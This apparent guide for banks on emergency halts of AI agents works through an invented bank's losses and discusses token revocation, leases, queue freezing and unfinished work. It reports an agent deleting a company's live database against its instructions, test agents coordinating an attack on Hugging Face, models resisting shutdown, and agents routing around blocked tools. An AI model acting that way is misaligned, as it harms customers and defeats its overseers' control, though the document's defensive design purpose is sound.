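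If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million. The SEC does not give the loss minute by minute, and the actual figure could have been quite different because the failed repair probably made later minutes more expensive than earlier ones. Disconnecting the router early would still have prevented most of the trades. The SEC concluded in its order that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

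One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when losses exceeded a limit, but the firm had not applied this control to the router. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

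The invented bank should therefore tell its staff to stop the agents before diagnosing the problem. If payments are going to unfamiliar accounts and nobody can explain why, the duty manager should stop the payment agents before anyone restores yesterday's directory. If the agents keep running during the repair, they could send another batch of payments to the wrong accounts.

The $10 million a minute is only an average, and it does not measure cash leaving an account, because Knight's loss depended on the prices of the unwanted shares it had bought and sold. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume, and some other investors received worse prices as a result.

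### A deletion in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed every other operation, including deletion. A single request deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. Crane says the agent's written instructions forbade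 destructive actions.

Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's API deleted data immediately, with no way to undo it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions requested through the API.

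The two accounts differ on who was to blame. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower access existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both men had an interest in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. They agree, however, that one valid request was enough to cause the deletion, with nothing in between to stop it.

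A halt ordered by a person could not have prevented this. Somebody would have had only nine seconds to see the request, understand that it concerned the live database and order the halt. Even an order in the fifth second might have been useless, because withdrawing the agent's permissions does not recall a request that another company has already accepted. Counting repeated actions would not have helped either, because the agent needed only one action.

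The protection has to be in place before the agent acts. A checkpoint can refuse the request or hold it until a person confirms, and the credential can omit permission to delete anything. Railway's 48-hour delay lets the request through but postpones its effect, so people have two days to notice and cancel it. Similarly, when an agent changes a supplier's account number, the invented bank could wait a day before paying into the new account.

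Railway later recovered the database, but Crane wrote his account before then. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he had only a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Recovering the data did not undo that disruption. A bank that relies on recovery also has to consider what its customers will do until the data is restored.

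### Hundreds of agents acting together

Knight's router repeated one error and the PocketOS agent acted alone, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many agents influencing one another. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a security test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examined records of the incident at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

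OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in.

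When a fault spreads like this, the rate of harm rises during the stopping time, so multiplying the initial rate by the stopping time gives too low a figure. Suppose one of the invented bank's payment agents starts paying the wrong accounts and passes the bad instruction to others, so the number of faulty agents doubles every minute. Each faulty agent sends out £30,000 a minute. In the first five minutes there are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 faulty agents, and together they send out £930,000. In the sixth minute, 32 faulty agents send out £960,000, so waiting one more minute roughly doubles the loss. Cutting off only the first agent after the fifth minute would hardly help, because the other faulty agents already have the instruction.

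Tracing the source also took time. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but the alert at first had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents might be responsible. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main group of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version.

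The delay was much longer if measured from the earliest warning signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the company's findings, dates the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months earlier. It also took weeks to establish the number of agents. Perez notes that the first account described a single system, and that the investigations published in late August replaced that account.

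The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking abilities, so the incident is not a forecast of how supplier-payment agents will behave. It is relevant to a bank because of the tracing. A separate credential for each agent and a complete record of calls at the gateway would shorten the search for the agents involved, but would not justify delaying the halt until the search was finished.

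### Which stop can catch which harm

Perez concludes that existing legal institutions are weak against small harms that add up and against catastrophes that unfold too fast for a court or agency to respond. A halt that depends on bank staff has similar weaknesses. The PocketOS deletion is an example of harm that happens too fast, while small harms can add up for weeks before anyone notices.

Suppose a rounding error makes the invented bank overpay each of 20,000 invoices a day by £2. The bank loses £40,000 a day, or £800,000 over 20 working days. The directory fault would cost that much in 40 seconds. No single overpayment looks wrong, so almost all the stopping time is spent on detection, and a halt that takes effect in five seconds is no better here than one that takes an hour. Comparing payments with invoices daily would limit the loss to about £40,000.

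The table matches each type of harm to the stops that can catch it.

| Type of harm | Example at the invented bank | What mainly determines the loss | Stop that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak | Agents overpay every invoice by £2 | Days or weeks before someone compares payments with invoices | Regular checks against the records, followed by a halt of the affected agents; an objective-based breaker if the leak comes from repeated work |
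| Fast stream | Payment agents send £1.2 million a minute to wrong accounts | Rate of harm multiplied by stopping time | A per-agent breaker if one agent exceeds its limit; an objective-based breaker if several agents repeat the same work; a global halt if many agents share a fault that neither breaker measures |
| Single irreversible act | An agent deletes the supplier records | Size of the one action | A per-agent breaker that blocks the action or holds it for approval beforehand; a global halt comes too late |
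| Coordinated fleet | Agents pass a bad instruction to one another | How fast the fault spreads and how long the bank waits to identify every agent involved | A global halt before tracing is complete; an objective-based breaker may trip earlier if the agents repeat work on one objective |

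## Building the global halt: withdrawing permissions within seconds

In the invented bank's five-minute stop, £400,000 went out after someone ordered the halt, because the order took 20 seconds to reach every agent. That delay depends on where the bank cuts the agents off and how it withdraws their permissions.

### Where a bank can stop an agent

Perez lists six places to halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors inside those servers, and the power supply. None stops everything. Cutting the power, for example, does nothing about payments already sent, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

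Most banks rent their models from another company and don't control the processors or the power, so the table below adapts Perez's list to the places a bank can use. It divides the tool interfaces into the gateway, the credentials and the receiving system because different teams usually run them. In the table, a helper is an agent that another agent has started.

| Place | What a stop there achieves | What it leaves running | Who usually controls it |
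|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent receives no new replies | Requests the model has already made; the agent's program, which may switch to another model | The model's supplier, though the bank can cut its own connection |
| Tool gateway | No new tool call gets through | Calls that have already passed; agents that keep retrying; any tool the agents can reach by another route | The bank's technology team |
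| Credentials | Other systems refuse the agent once they learn of the withdrawal | Tokens that other systems still accept | The bank's identity team, or an outside firm for its own service |
| Running process | The agent's program ends | Live credentials; helpers on other machines; copies that restart automatically | The bank's operations team or its cloud supplier |
| Receiving system, such as the payments interface | That system accepts nothing more from agents | The agents' access to every other system | The team or outside firm that runs the system |

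The gateway is the best place to start, because the bank controls it and one change there cuts off every tool behind it. This works only if the agents have no other route to those tools. Perez notes that a program cut off from one tool may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. An agent can do this without being malicious. If the invented bank refused only payment calls, an agent trying to settle an invoice might email a clerk to request a manual payment. A global halt should therefore refuse calls to every tool, including email, and the payments interface should accept agents' requests only from the gateway.

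Perez adds a seventh place, the channels agents use to communicate with one another, which the attack on Hugging Face revealed. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that OpenAI had meant them to read but not change. A bank whose agents pass work to one another should be able to close these channels. Otherwise, a bad instruction can keep spreading among agents that have lost their tools and resurface when the bank restores those tools.

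### Why telling the agent to stop is not a control

The bank cannot rely on a message telling all 400 agents to stop. A language model receives such a message as text, along with its goal and everything else it has read, and may give the goal more weight. The agent's program may also hold the message until the current step ends. Perez reports that some models resisted being shut down in controlled tests, although the tests do not show how common this is.

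Agents can also obey too readily. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. If the invented bank's agents obeyed any message that appeared to come from the duty manager, an attacker could stop them or order them to do something more harmful.

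The stop command should therefore go to ordinary software outside the agents. That software should check who sent the command and whether they are authorized to, then close the gateway whatever the agents do. The bank can then message the agents to record how far they had got, as long as nothing depends on their reading the message.

### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

Many systems control access through OAuth, a standard in which a program sends an access token with each request and uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the current one expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs for access tokens. A self-contained token carries its own permissions, so the receiving system can check it without contacting the server that issued it. The other design is a reference number that the receiving system has to look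 up at the issuing server each time.

Self-contained tokens are fast and keep working when the issuing server is down because the receiving system doesn't need to contact that server. This also means the receiving system doesn't find out when a token has been withdrawn. If the invented bank gave its forty payment agents 15-minute tokens and never rechecked them, the agents could continue for up to 15 minutes after the halt and send out as much as £18 million. The worst case assumes that all forty have just renewed their tokens. If renewals were spread evenly over time, the average token would have seven and a half minutes left and the exposure would be about £9 million.

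Many tokens last longer. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives a default token lifetime of one hour for Entra ID, the company's login and identity service. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) reports that an access token already in use can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. The invented bank's agents would need 83 minutes to pay all 20,000 invoices in a day's queue, worth £100 million.

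Shorter-lived tokens reduce the exposure, but Microsoft tried them and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. Its customers use office software on many kinds of device, all of which have to renew their tokens on time. A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by using short-lived permissions only between its gateway and its own halt service.

### Revoking tokens

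A bank can withdraw a token before it expires by adding it to a revocation list, a file of cancelled tokens that each receiving system downloads at intervals. The worst-case delay is the interval plus the time to publish the list. If the invented bank's payments interface downloaded the list every five minutes, £6 million could leave the bank between downloads.

OAuth has its own revocation request, in which a program tells the issuing server to cancel a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it for a program that is tidying up after itself, for example when a user logs out, and several features make it awkward for an emergency:

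- Each request names one token, and the server checks that the token belongs to the program making the request. A halt service would need a separate administrative function to cancel the tokens of 400 agents.
- Servers must support the cancellation of refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends support for access tokens. Where a server lacks it, cancelling the refresh token leaves the current access token alive.
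- The server sends the same success reply for a cancelled token as for one it does not recognise. If the bank submits the wrong token, the reply does not reveal the mistake.
- If the server replies that it is unavailable, the bank must assume that the token still exists and try again.

Even a successful cancellation may take time to reach all the issuer's servers. The IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026) proposes another way to request revocation, for cases where a separate identity provider handles the login. It was still a draft in February 2026.

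When someone revokes a session, the issuing server pushes a signal to every connected system, which can then refuse the session's token before it expires. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard format for these signals. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) applies it to "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page lists 2 September 2025 as the approval date for three final specifications for such signals.

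A product that supports CAEP may still not stop an agent quickly. The standard lets the receiving system restrict access, but that system still has to do it. The draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) requires a conforming product to support only one of three uses, so a product can conform without supporting session revocation. If the receiving system does not specify how it wants to get its notices, it has to collect them at intervals, which brings back the delay of a revocation list. A bank buying such a product should specify session revocation and immediate delivery of notices.

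Microsoft aims for its service to respond in near real time but warns that the signal may take up to 15 minutes to arrive, during which the invented bank could again lose £18 million. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day, so a bank that tried to halt its agents by removing them from a permitted group might have to wait until the next day. Revoking the agents' sessions would be faster.

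Relying on signals also lets Microsoft issue tokens that last longer, up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) questions whether the longer lifetime is always a good thing. A system that misses the signal may continue to accept the token until it expires.

Coverage is limited too. Microsoft built the first version for its email, chat and document services. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that the feature can also, within minutes, cut off some software identities from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. The software has to request the feature, and scope and licensing limits apply. The feature would not stop a call to the invented bank's own payments interface unless the bank built support for the signals into that interface.

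### Halt flags and leases

A halt flag is a single stored value, either "running" or "halted", that the gateway reads before it passes any call. The delay is the time it takes to write the new value and read it. If that takes one second, £20,000 leaves the invented bank in that time. The halt takes longer if engineers let the gateway reuse an old reading to save time. Reusing each reading for 30 seconds would raise the exposure to £600,000.

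The gateway needs a rule for what to do when it cannot read the flag's value. A lease provides one, because it is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. Perez describes proposals to build the same idea into AI processors, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation.

In the invented bank, the gateway would hold the lease for all the agents. It requests a new one from the halt service every second, and each lease lasts five seconds. After a halt, the service grants no more leases. A gateway that renewed just before the order can pass calls for another five seconds, so about £100,000 could still leave the bank, plus any work already in progress. If a brief network fault blocks one renewal, the gateway has three more chances to renew before it must close.

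The gateway should count the five-second lease from the moment it sends its request. If it counted from when the reply arrived, a three-second delay would extend the lease to eight seconds. It should also use a timer that measures elapsed time rather than the computer's clock, because a correction to the clock could lengthen the lease.

The table compares the methods at the invented bank's normal rate of £1.2 million a minute. The exposures exclude work already in progress, and all the delays are invented except Microsoft's figure.

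| Method | Worst-case delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token that nobody rechecks | 15 minutes | £18 million |
| Pushed signal, with the longest delay Microsoft mentions | 15 minutes | £18 million |
| Revocation list downloaded every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | £6 million |
| Five-second lease | 5 seconds | £100,000 |
| Halt flag read on every call | 1 second | £20,000 |

The bank should use the flag and the lease together. The flag closes the gateway in about a second if the gateway can reach the halt service. If that connection fails, the gateway closes when its lease runs out. The bank should still revoke the tokens, because an agent may hold one that works without the gateway.

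### The halt procedure

For the invented bank, a global halt would run as follows.

1. **Set the flag.** The duty officer uses a physical security key to order the halt. The halt service records the officer's name and the time, changes the flag to "halted" and grants no more leases.
2. **Refuse new calls.** Every copy of the gateway refuses every tool call from an agent and logs the attempt. The task queues freeze at the same time.
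3. **Revoke credentials.** The identity team's software blocks new tokens, cancels the existing ones and tells the receiving systems to refuse the agents.
4. **Block new agents and helpers.** The software that starts agents refuses all requests, including automatic restarts and requests from other agents. It also lists every helper that is still running.
5. **Stop the processes.** The operations team saves a copy of each agent's memory and open sessions, then ends its program.
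6. **Confirm that calls have ceased.** Staff check the records of the payments interface and other receiving systems for any agent call accepted after the halt.

Software should start steps 2 to 4 together, so that a slow reply from the identity system does not delay the gateway. Only the first two steps have to finish within seconds. The rest can take minutes if the gateway is the only route to the tools.

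AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends isolating a single agent by first saving its memory, sessions and pending operations, then withdrawing its credentials and alerting the workflows that depend on it. This order protects the evidence, and AWS aims to contain the agent within minutes. But if saving the evidence took 30 seconds, the invented bank's forty payment agents could send out £600,000 in the meantime. Closing the gateway first stops the payments and leaves each agent's memory intact for investigators.

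AWS's advice on withdrawing an agent's credentials also suits a global halt. AWS recommends attaching a deny-all rule to the agent's access role and keeping the role in place, so investigators can see what the role allowed. It also warns against ending an agent's program without revoking its credentials, because the agent could restart with the same identity and permissions.

If each of the forty payment agents had started three helper programs, a list of the bank's 400 registered agents would omit all 120 helpers. The gateway should give each helper a credential linked to that of the agent that started it, so that withdrawing the agent's credential also disables the helper's. It should refuse any program it cannot identify.

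The final check has to use the receiving systems' records, because the halt service's own log shows only the commands it sent. The payments interface normally records about 40 agent payments every ten seconds, so once work already in progress has finished, ten seconds without a payment is good evidence that the halt worked. The same gap is much weaker evidence for an agent that changes one customer record a day. For such agents, the bank could run a dummy agent that has the same permissions and constantly reads a test record. If the dummy agent can still read the record after the halt, the other agents still have access too.

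### Cached credentials and borrowed logins

A program usually keeps its access token in memory and reuses it until it expires. If the token is refused before then, Microsoft's newer software discards it and requests another. This helps when an employee has moved to a different network, but an agent built the same way would get a new token after a halt unless the issuing server refused the request. The bank therefore has to block renewal as well as cancel the current token.

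The bank may not know where all the tokens are. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The safest design keeps the payment credential inside the gateway and gives the agent a token that works only there. A copy of the agent's token would then be useless at the payments interface, and the bank could cut off every agent without finding every copy. This design makes the gateway a more valuable target for an attacker, so the bank should allow only a few people to administer it.

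Some agents use a person's login. Suppose thirty of the invented bank's agents use the logins of thirty payment clerks. The payments interface cannot distinguish an agent's requests from a clerk's. Revoking those logins would stop the agents but also lock out the clerks, just when the bank needs people to send urgent payments.

Each agent should have its own identity, with a record of the person it works for. If an older system cannot support this, the agent should at least have its own session. A CAEP notice can identify a single session, so a receiving system that supports it could end the agent's session and leave the clerk's open. A bank with neither arrangement should decide in advance which clerks need a second login for emergencies.

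### Agents that other companies run

A vendor's agent may run on the vendor's servers, where the bank can't end the program or save its memory. The bank can still block the agent at the bank's gateway, cancel the credentials it issued to the vendor and remove the software connection between the two firms. If the invented bank used a vendor's agent to check supplier details, these steps would stop the agent from changing the supplier directory, but not from acting on data it had already copied or using its access at a third company.

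*What should teams do when AI agent access needs to be cut*, from NHIMG, an advisory site on software identities, warns that an agent is hardest to stop when it works across several online services that issue tokens independently, because those services share no kill switch. Deleting the agent's account on one service can leave stored tokens and permissions on others. For each agent, the bank needs a list of these services, with the command that cuts off access to each and a contact who answers at night.

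Perez found no legal instrument that requires companies sharing an agent system to help one another stop it. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers, but the provision does not cover what they owe each other during a stop. Perez compares the problem to the response to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the worm, but nobody could compel a member to act, because any member could leave.

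Perez proposes that, before the system goes live, a plan should bind every party whose help would be needed to stop it. A bank can get much of this by contract, at least from firms that want its business. The contract should state how quickly the vendor must end the agent's program, what records it must keep and how it will prove that the agent has stopped. Until the proof arrives, the bank should treat the agent as still running and keep blocking its access to the bank's systems.

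### Several regions

Large banks run copies of their systems in different regions so that one can take over when another fails, but this can undo a halt. If a halt made the invented bank's London gateway stop responding, the network might treat the gateway as broken and send the agents' calls to a copy in Dublin that had not yet received the order. A halted gateway should therefore keep answering calls with an explicit refusal, and the network should not redirect refused calls.

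The halt service needs copies as well, or the failure of one data centre would stop every agent. But a copy that has not received the halt could continue to grant leases. One solution is to have three copies and require each gateway to hold current leases from two of them. A halt takes effect once two copies have recorded it, because at most one copy can then still grant leases and a gateway needs two. In general, if *h* of *n* copies have recorded the halt and a gateway needs leases from *l* copies, no gateway can renew when *h* + *l* is greater than *n* (here, 2 + 2 > 3).

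The bank can then lose one copy without stopping its agents, since the other two can still grant leases. The remaining weakness is a network fault that lets the duty officer reach only one copy while the gateways can reach the other two. The officer should therefore also be able to close each region's gateway directly. The halt is complete only when every gateway has either confirmed that it is closed or reached the end of its last lease.

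### When the gateway cannot reach the halt service

If the connection fails for longer than a lease lasts, the gateway must either refuse all calls or allow them even though someone may have ordered a halt. Suppose the invented bank loses the connection for three minutes. Refusing calls delays 720 payments worth £3.6 million. Allowing them does no harm if the agents are working correctly, but if the supplier directory is corrupt, the same £3.6 million goes to the wrong accounts and the duty officer cannot prevent it.

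Whether to allow or refuse calls during an outage depends on how much a delay costs and how likely the bank is to need a halt in that time. If the bank needs a halt in one of every thousand outages, allowing calls costs an average of £5 per £5,000 payment. Refusing is cheaper if a three-minute delay costs less than that, as it usually will for a supplier invoice. This assumes that every payment goes astray when a halt is needed and that the bank recovers none of the money. If it usually recovered 60%, the break-even cost would fall to £2.

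One in a thousand may also be too low, because the two events are not independent. A faulty software update could break both the connection and the agents. An attacker who controlled the agents would have reason to cut the connection first. If the gateway allowed calls whenever the halt service was unreachable, cutting that one link would disable the emergency stop.

Process plants face a similar choice. Perez describes a design in which a loss of power or signal automatically moves the plant towards a safe state. This is the industry's usual practice, although the main technical standard does not require it.

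The objection to refusing calls is that an outage of the halt service then becomes an outage of every agent. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the bank could exploit this, and a failure lasting several hours could make the bank miss payment deadlines. Extra copies of the service and staff who can send urgent payments reduce that risk. They do not remove it, so the bank should set the rule separately for each tool:

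- The gateway should refuse payments and changes to records as soon as its lease runs out.
- It might allow an agent to read low-risk information, such as public exchange rates, for a few more minutes. It should not allow access to customer files, because a compromised agent could copy them.
- Some tools need a substitute. If an agent screens card payments for fraud, refusing its calls could let every payment through unchecked or hold up every customer. The bank should switch to a simpler screening program that does not use an agent.

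The length of the lease is also part of this decision, since a gateway allows calls without fresh permission until the lease ends. A 30-second lease would use more than half of the 50 seconds that a £1 million loss limit allows for average payments, and would exceed the 10 seconds it allows for payments at the cap. A five-second lease fits both, though it uses half the time allowed for payments at the cap.

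### Separate systems and credentials

The halt service should not share servers, cloud accounts or administrator logins with the agents. If they run on the same servers, hundreds of agents caught in a loop could use so much computing power that the halt command is delayed. If they share a cloud account, anyone who takes over the account controls both. The duty officer's login also needs to work when the bank's main login system is down, since that system may be part of the emergency.

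The agents must not be able to change the flag, extend a lease or alter the gateway's rules. Perez argues that checking the stop command and carrying it out should both be independent of the agent. A bank should block less obvious routes too, so an agent that writes software should have no access to the gateway's code, and an agent that manages staff permissions should not be able to remove the duty officer's.

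Attackers can still target a separate safety system. Perez describes Triton, malicious software found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Attackers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A bank should therefore require two people to approve any change to the halt service and alert both duty officers whenever its code or settings change.

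The credential used to order a halt should permit nothing else, so that someone who steals it cannot start agents or move money. A restart should require approval from two people, as AWS also recommends, and they should hold separate credentials for it.

The flag also makes a false halt easier to reverse than disabling accounts would. Microsoft says its document and chat services typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change when an administrator disables an account and immediately re-enables it, and its email service takes 35 to 40. The invented bank could therefore let the duty officer close the gateway and delay the later steps of the halt for a minute or two. If the alarm proves false within that time and two people approve the restart, they can reopen the gateway without restoring any accounts.

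## Freezing task queues and settling unfinished work

Withdrawing permissions stops the agents but leaves their unfinished jobs in the queue. Suppose the invented bank has 6,000 supplier invoices in its task queue when the duty officer orders a halt, and staff leave the queue as it is. When the gateway reopens two hours later, the forty payment agents resume at full speed and send out £30 million in 25 minutes. Some of those jobs may contain wrong account numbers that an agent copied from the supplier directory before the halt, and correcting the directory does not change the numbers already in the jobs.

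A halt can also create work. An agent's program usually treats a refused call as an ordinary failure and schedules a retry. If it retries once a minute and gives up after five attempts, a ten-minute halt puts a valid invoice in the list of failed jobs, where it may sit unnoticed. Timers keep running, so a payment run due during the halt may start as soon as access returns. Messages that agents have left for each other also remain after the halt.

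Even an agent that looks idle may have unfinished work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which examined 35,037 sessions of coding agents in production, found that agents are often waiting for a person's approval, another agent's result or a new instruction. If a clerk approves a payment during a stop, the agent may try to send it as soon as the gateway reopens. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around a model, therefore recommends that a stop withdraw every open approval request. It also lists a fault in which the model receives the message "denied, do not retry" for a withdrawn request. The agent might then abandon a valid invoice that nobody had rejected.

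### How to freeze a queue

Software should start the freeze at the moment the gateway closes, and carry it out in this order:

1. Stop handing out jobs, so that no agent starts anything new.
2. Stop accepting jobs from agents, which may be passing on the fault. Invoices from the accounts system can go into a separate holding queue.
3. Suspend retries and timers, including the count of attempts, so that refusals during the halt do not use up a job's chances.
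4. Keep each job's original position and deadline.
5. Record a snapshot of every job: its contents, its deadline, the number of attempts so far and the agent that holds it.

Commercial queues differ in what a single command can stop. Microsoft's *Suspend and reactivate messaging entities (disable)* describes separate Service Bus settings that block incoming jobs, outgoing jobs or both. A system that tries to add a job while incoming jobs are blocked gets an error, so the invented bank's accounts system would have to keep the invoice and resubmit it later. Google Cloud's *gcloud tasks queues pause* describes a command that stops tasks from running but still accepts new ones, so a faulty agent could keep adding tasks during the pause.

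When a queue restarts, the order of jobs matters if one depends on another. For example, after a supplier changes banks, one job might update the account number and the next pay an invoice. If they run in reverse order, the money goes to the old account. A person also needs to review deadlines, because a payment due at 4 p.m. may no longer be useful at 6 p.m.

A queue that stays frozen too long can lose its tasks. Google's queues delete a task after 31 days by default, whether or not it has run, according to Pulumi, a company whose software configures cloud services. Few halts last that long, but an investigation of one suspect queue might, and then the snapshot is the only record of what the queue held.

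### When an agent disappears while holding a job

When Amazon's queue service, SQS, hands a job to a worker, it keeps the job in the queue but hides it from other workers for a set time, 30 seconds by default, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*. The worker must delete the job when finished. If the worker crashes or loses its connection first, the job reappears and another worker can take it.

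Returning undeleted jobs to the queue prevents lost work in normal operation but is dangerous in a halt. Suppose the invented bank ends an agent's program just after the agent has sent a payment. Nothing deletes the job, so it becomes available again 30 seconds later, with no sign that the payment was sent. The bank could hide the job for longer, but SQS allows at most 12 hours from when the worker first received it. A halt lasting a whole weekend would exceed that limit, so the bank needs a separate control that stops all workers from collecting jobs.

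Temporal is a workflow system that runs long jobs step by step and keeps a history of each one. Its server can't tell that a worker has crashed or lost contact, so it waits for a time limit to expire and then forces a retry, according to Temporal's *detecting activity failures*. Pausing a step prevents further retries, but according to Temporal's *Activity Operations*, an attempt already under way continues unless the worker sends the server regular progress reports, called heartbeats.

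Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether a cancelled step can still take effect. A step without heartbeats took effect after Temporal had reported it cancelled, while the same step with heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing. Khan also found at least one such late effect in each of six widely used agent frameworks. A cancellation message is therefore weak evidence that a run's payment did not go out.

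Temporal can pause a whole workflow too. According to Temporal's *workflow pause*, a paused workflow rejects status queries, so staff should collect the status first or read it from the stored history. A cancellation request takes effect only after someone lifts the pause, but a termination request takes effect at once. Temporal doesn't go back and start scheduled runs that fell within the pause. If the invented bank's 6 p.m. payment run were one of them, someone would have to start it by hand.

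### Cutting work off or letting it finish

An immediate cut-off limits the harm but leaves more jobs half done. Suppose each of the 40 payment agents prepares its next payment while it waits for confirmation of the last. Letting them all finish sends out 40 more payments, worth a total of £200,000 at the average payment size or £1 million if every payment is at the cap. Cutting them off instead leaves staff with 40 half-prepared payments to check, which would take less than seven hours of clerks' time at ten minutes each.

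If the supplier directory is corrupt, all 40 payments would go to the wrong place, so the bank should stop the agents immediately. It should also do so when an attacker may be involved or nobody knows the cause. Letting current steps finish is safer when the actions themselves are sound, for example before planned maintenance or when the model's supplier has announced it will withdraw the model in an hour. It may also be safer when the interruption itself would cause damage, as when an agent has moved half of a customer's records to a new system.

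Under either choice, ordinary software outside the agents should keep receiving payment confirmations and recording them in the accounts. This moves no money and leaves staff fewer payment outcomes to look up.

A bank that plans to let steps finish should check that its systems allow enough time. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) studied 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a framework for writing agents. LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish after a stop signal, but Docker, the platform that commonly runs the server, kills the program after 10 seconds by default. All eight deployments the researchers could assess had kept the 10-second limit. Banks may configure their systems more carefully than open-source projects do, but they start from the same defaults.

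Interrupted work may also resume incorrectly or not at all. Of 61 systems that ran agents in the background, 54 had no way to resume an interrupted run. When Mastouri and colleagues interrupted two systems that could resume, both repeated the step they had been on. If that step is a payment, the system can pay twice.

### What to save before ending the agents' programs

An agent's working memory usually disappears with its program. In the same study, 99 of the 265 systems that needed to keep information between requests lost it in an ordinary restart. Before ending any program, the invented bank should save:

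- the text each agent was working from, including its goal, its instructions and the tool replies it had read, since a hidden instruction may be among them;
- every call that passed the gateway without a confirmation, with its time, amount, recipient and any reference number;
- the queue snapshot, with the times at which hidden jobs will reappear;
- messages between agents, and a list of helpers showing which agent started each;
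- open approval requests and recent approvals, with the names of those who gave them;
- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and supplier directory in use at the time.

JPMorgan Chase recommends keeping enough records to reconstruct who authorised an important action, under what authority, and how that authority passed from one agent to another. Without these records, a bank might find that an agent paid the wrong supplier but not whether a clerk, a schedule or another agent had triggered the payment.

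The copies belong in storage that no agent can reach. They may contain customers' details and working credentials, so the bank should restrict who can open them. The queue freeze must also cover jobs that reappear while staff are making the copies.

### Sorting the unfinished work

Staff then have to find out how far each job got, especially whether it passed what Khan calls the commit point, after which the tool can no longer undo the action by itself. For a payment, the commit point is the request that makes the payments system send the money.

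| State at the halt | How staff recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | The gateway has no record of passing a payment request for the job | Hold it, and check its contents against corrected data before release |
| Sent but unconfirmed | The gateway passed the request, but no confirmation has arrived | Query the payments system, and do not send a new payment until the outcome is clear |
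| Confirmed | The payments system shows the payment as complete | Leave the payment alone, and correct the accounts if they disagree |
| Part of a longer sequence | Some of the job's steps have taken effect and others have not | Complete the remaining steps or compensate for the earlier ones |

If confirmations take ten seconds, as assumed earlier, about 40 payments are unconfirmed when the halt takes effect. Most confirmations arrive shortly afterwards, and an employee looks up the remaining payments. A result of "no record found" is ambiguous, because the request may never have arrived or the payments system may not have processed it yet.

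Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat an action when they receive no reply, using nine recent models and six simulated business services. When a service had carried out the action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models checked the records first and repeated the action in only 0.5% of trials. When the original request was still in transit, the same check found nothing, and those models repeated the action in 56% of trials. Li proves that checking alone cannot rule out a duplicate, even with a better model, unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in transit.

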